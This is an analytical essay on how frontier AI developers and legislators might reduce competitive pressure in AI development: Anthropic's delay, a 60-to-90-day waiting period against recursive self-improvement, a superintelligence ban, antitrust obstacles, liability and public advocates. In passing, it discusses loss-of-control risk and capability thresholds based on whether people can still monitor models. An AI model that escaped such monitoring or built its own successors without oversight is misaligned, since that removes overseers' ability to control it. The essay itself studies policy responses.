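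The delay also set back work on the models' capabilities. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from that work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which recovers part of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors thought the delay cost the company nothing.

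Most of these steps have not yet faced a long test, though Anthropic did hold Mythos back for about four months despite losing part of its lead. The pretraining delay was still running in early December 2026, and Amodei says he will extend it if security has not improved enough by January. The 14-day rule is an experiment that Anthropic can end. OpenAI set the length of its own pause and can bring back a shelved model whenever it likes. Both companies also kept selling other products, and Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

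In April, Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its rivals' conduct as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of risk. He promised to admit he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. The November delay partly meets that test. It came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge, so the company evidently did not need the pledge to hold back. But outsiders can't base plans on restraint that the company decides case by case.

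### Is restraint by one company pointless?

A six-week delay alone does almost nothing to slow the field, so a delay meant only to gain time is little more than symbolic. It does more for safety when the company uses it to improve security. During its delay, Anthropic began training sensitive models on isolated computers, and UA.News reports that it fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These measures make its models harder to steal even if no rival copies them.

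The more serious objection is that restraint is self-defeating, because a careful company falls behind and loses its influence. Whether that happens depends on how much the company gives up. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and still raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. METR also found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. A smaller company might not survive such a delay. But a leading developer that says restraint would destroy it should have to say how long its lead is and how much of that lead the precaution would use up.

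If taking a precaution really would put a much more dangerous rival ahead, the developer can defend continuing without it as the lesser evil. It would still have to choose the least harmful way to remain competitive, and it could not use this argument to excuse an unnecessary break-in or a late warning.

Karnofsky worries that while the evidence of danger is unclear, other people may think a company that stops alone is raising a false alarm and take the next warning less seriously. But Williams and Freund think that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted others to act. The events of November don't show which view is right. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. But according to Tech Trenches, it gave no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, so the statement required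 little of OpenAI.

### Working for rules that bind rivals

A developer that says it would take more care if its rivals had to do the same should push for a rule that requires all of them to. If it opposes such a rule, competition is probably not its only reason for hurrying. It should publish the laws it proposes, support them even if they reduce its profits, and give legislators evidence that may embarrass it. Anthropic's policy requires part of this. When the company justifies a high risk by comparing itself with rivals, it must report what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation.

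Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that Anthropic's efforts lagged behind its own reasoning. Its record since then is mixed. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October that the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would weaken parts of California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Two days later, a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would revise the wording. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

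As a smaller step, OpenAI plans to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If other developers published the same figures, each would have less need to guess about its rivals.

Rules that a leading company proposes may also protect it from competition. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic can easily afford government testing, an embedded evaluator and the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require after each frontier model. A company still trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with much less money. The same rules could protect hospitals from both companies, but legislators should decide what the rules require after hearing from people who have no shares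 in either company.

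## Which shared rules would reduce the pressure and protect outsiders?

A shared rule can keep careful developers from falling behind careless ones and can protect third parties, but some rules do only one. If all frontier developers agreed to release new models only twice a year, none would fall behind by waiting. But third parties such as hospitals would be no safer unless the developers used the time to finish their safeguards. A fund that paid hospitals for their losses would help the hospitals but might not reduce the competitive pressure on developers.

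### Proposals from inside the companies

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

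The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful when each developer holds back only if it expects the others to, a situation known as a stag hunt. A slowdown would give third parties more time for oversight to improve, but the statement contains no limit on any product and no promise to pay anyone.

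OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is more specific about what to limit. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and to prove they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

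The company says such standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. They would mainly protect third parties from a loss of control. But a model far below any limit on superintelligence could still help an attacker shut down a hospital, and two models with the same perplexity can have very different safeguards.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed that developers might collectively limit how much AI capabilities grow each year, with an international authority to inspect the largest projects. More than three years later, nobody has set a figure for the limit or been appointed to enforce it.

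### A legal speed limit

Amodei wants Congress to act. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises the five principles he proposed for legislation:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to that of employees.
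4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones.
5. Developers meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. An agency could extend it considerably. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

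A simple calculation shows how the control rod would work. Suppose a developer needs 200 days to build a successor with its old model's help, and the new model makes the same work *k* times as fast. If the developer has to wait *w* days before switching to the new model, the successor takes

*w* + (200 − *w*)/*k*

days. The table compares no wait with Anthropic's own 14-day rule and the two lengths Amodei suggests for the law.

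| New model makes the work faster by a factor of | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 days | 107 days | 130 days | 145 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 33 days | 74 days | 101 days |
| 50 | 4 days | 18 days | 63 days | 92 days |

A 90-day wait before using a new model to build its successor makes the work take 45 per cent longer if the model doubles the speed of development, and five times as long if the model makes development ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most. It would stop working if old models became good enough to build a successor within the waiting period, which is one reason to let an agency extend the wait.

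A legal wait would apply to every developer in the United States, so a careful one would not fall behind its American rivals. But the wait would restrict only how a developer uses a model in its own research. A hospital's protection would depend much more on the independent tests and the government's power to block a model.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Casar want to go further than slowing AI development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

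People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

If the government could enforce it, the ban would remove much of the pressure inside the United States, because no American company could win by building superintelligence first. It would also protect everyone from the extinction risk of American superintelligence. Hospitals would benefit too, because the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the sponsors' summary, which includes no compensation for victims.

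A permanent ban is also much harder to justify than a six-week delay. If superintelligence would cure most diseases, the ban would deprive patients of those cures permanently. Its supporters have to show that safety work could never make the risk acceptable, or that ordinary AI would provide most of the cures anyway. They could also reply that the ban, unlike extinction, is reversible because a later Congress could repeal it.

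### When competitors agree to slow down

Developers could try to agree on a slowdown, but competition law may prevent this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm, but they condemn some, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification.

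In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. A court that weighed the pause's benefits might still not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act.

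Written commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating reassure each developer that its rivals have paused, but they are also good evidence of an agreement, which makes the pause easier to attack in court. Felstead considers a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses. This scheme is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

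On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying chatbot subscribers brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They say that an agreed slowdown would give them less for their money, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*. They also cite the employees' statement, so the same statement that helps rivals trust one another may become evidence against the companies. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own.

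Amodei has asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Koenig (2026) writes in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

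Developers probably don't need an antitrust waiver to warn one another about a security flaw. In 2014 the US competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

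A broad exemption from competition law could also harm outsiders. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion in total, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. In that case, competition law protected the people who breathe the exhaust. An exemption for all safety talks might shelter a similar agreement among AI developers to do no more than the legal minimum.

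In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the competition experts consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Companies can already ask the agencies for an opinion on a particular plan, but Just Security points out that this often takes months. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

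Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that obliges developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the competition-law problem would largely disappear. Such a law would also move the decision from the companies to a legislature, where people who bear the risk have at least some chance of being heard.

### Making developers pay for harm

A government can also let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the developer's activity caused her loss, but not that the developer was careless. American courts already apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argues for extending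 it to advanced AI. Amodei would instead keep liability based on fault.

If strict liability makes the developer in the opening example pay $10 million per hospital shutdown, it can expect to pay $20 million if it hurries and $5 million if it waits. Waiting therefore saves it $15 million in expected liability. But if waiting also means spending $10 million on safeguards and losing $90 million in profits to a rival, the developer will still hurry.

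The hospitals would receive their money, but the race would continue, because waiting would pay only if damages were nearly seven times the actual loss. If a law made both developers finish their safeguards, the rival could no longer take the $90 million by releasing first. The developer would then weigh only the $10 million cost of the work against the $15 million it saves in damages. Liability and regulation are therefore more effective together than either is alone, which supports Amodei's view that an AI law should not replace liability.

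Liability also fails when the developer cannot pay. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance, and the same requirement for developers would guarantee payment up to the limit of the policy. Insurers can also charge careless developers more, which gives developers a financial reason to be careful before anyone is hurt. However, insurers have very few past claims to base prices on, and no policy can compensate people for extinction.

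Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil proposes awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a fault in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The developer can ignore the other $900 billion, an expected loss of $90 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident. If a court would add $9 billion to the damages for that accident, the developer's expected liability rises by the missing $90 million, which gives it a reason to fix the fault before a disaster.

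The extra damages in this example are 900 times the actual loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the loss would be constitutional, so judges could hardly adopt the whole proposal on their own. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance. A much smaller addition would still give developers more reason to take care.

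A compensation fund would help victims who cannot trace their loss to a particular developer. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance and must share the cost of a larger accident at any of their plants, up to about $16 billion in all. A similar fund for AI could pay a hospital that knows an attacker used a frontier model but not which one. Developers would have reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of each other's accidents. But unless contributions rose with risk, careful developers would subsidise careless ones.

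### The rules already in force

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The table compares it with the main binding rules in California and the European Union.

| Rule | What it requires or changes | Penalty for the company | What a victim can do |
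|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | none in law | nothing under the accord |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | a published safety framework and incident reports | up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues | report an incident to the state |
| California's Assembly Bill 316 | a developer cannot blame its AI's autonomy for the harm | loss of that defence | sue under ordinary liability law |
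| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | complain to a national authority |

A $1 million penalty would hardly change a decision that is worth $100 million to the developer. A fine under the EU Act might, because a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion. The EU Act also covers American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, so a careful European developer is not at a disadvantage to them there. But the fine goes to the public budget, and victims have to seek damages under other laws.

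None of these rules makes a developer wait for a rival, or wait before using a new model in its own research. President Trump would oppose a federal law that did. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in". Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump can veto it. Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

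### A cartel in the name of safety

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said that regulation combined with an exemption from competition law "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using safety as a pretext for a cartel. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral also suspect the leading companies of seeking rules that would hold back competitors, though these developers have their own interest in the matter because they want to catch up.

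The suspicion is most reasonable when companies want to agree in private. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. The same concern applies to OpenAI's preferred measure of progress. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting people who own no shares in any developer set the thresholds, and by paying for new companies' tests. They should not exempt a company just because it is small, since a small company's model can also shut down a hospital.

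Liability gives the leading companies less control, because they do not decide who may enter the market. But compulsory insurance could still shut out a new company with little money, unless the required cover depended on how dangerous its models were.

Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, opposes an exemption, arguing that developers "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe products. He is right about a developer's own safeguards, but his argument is less convincing when applied to the pace of the whole field. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause for six months. Felstead notes that none did, because no company could be confident that the others would follow.

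### Powerful regulators and absent rivals

An agency that can block a model or extend a waiting period has great power over the industry. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials in charge of it. Those officials might favour companies they hope to work for, or a president might use the agency to punish a company he dislikes.

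Legislators could require the agency to publish its reasons and let companies and victims appeal its decisions in court. Keeping other protections in place also helps. If states may go further than federal law, as Amodei wants, a captured federal agency could not remove every safeguard. Under a government that wants to encourage superintelligence, an agency is at least as likely to do too little as too much.

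Competition from China is a bigger problem for some rules than for others. Liability and safety tests take little time and can apply to any company that sells in the United States. A waiting period can cause a much longer delay. In the earlier calculation, a 90-day wait sets developers back 45 days per model if each new model doubles the speed of the work. If China kept going at full speed, an American lead of seven months would last through four such models. If each new model makes the work ten times as fast, the wait sets developers back 81 days per model, and the lead would run out during the third model.

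The waiting period would therefore depend most on Chinese cooperation when it was most useful, unless Chinese companies also slowed down because they had fewer new American models to learn from. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He supports three bills, including one on chip security. That may be enough for the first few waiting periods, but a longer slowdown would require an agreement that both sides can check.

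### Who speaks for the people harmed?

Third parties have had little part in writing these rules. Employees wrote the July statement, chief executives wrote the November proposals, and a president and six companies signed the accord. The plaintiffs in the competition case are paying customers who want better products. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, AI experts would advise the new department, but the sponsors' summary lists no places for hospitals, displaced workers or bereaved families.

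Elections give Americans some influence, but few people vote on AI alone, and a translator who has lost her clients to AI has no lobbyist. Many US states address a similar imbalance by appointing a public advocate to represent households when an electricity company wants to raise prices. A law on frontier AI could create such an advocate, paid for by a levy on developers, with access to confidential test results and the right to challenge decisions in court. The law could also let victims sue developers that break safety rules, instead of leaving enforcement entirely to the government.

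People in other countries would need more protection, because an American advocate would not represent them and they cannot vote in American elections. Foreigners can sue in American courts, but judges often dismiss these cases in favour of courts where the harm occurred. Congress could guarantee foreigners a hearing in American courts when the developer is American.
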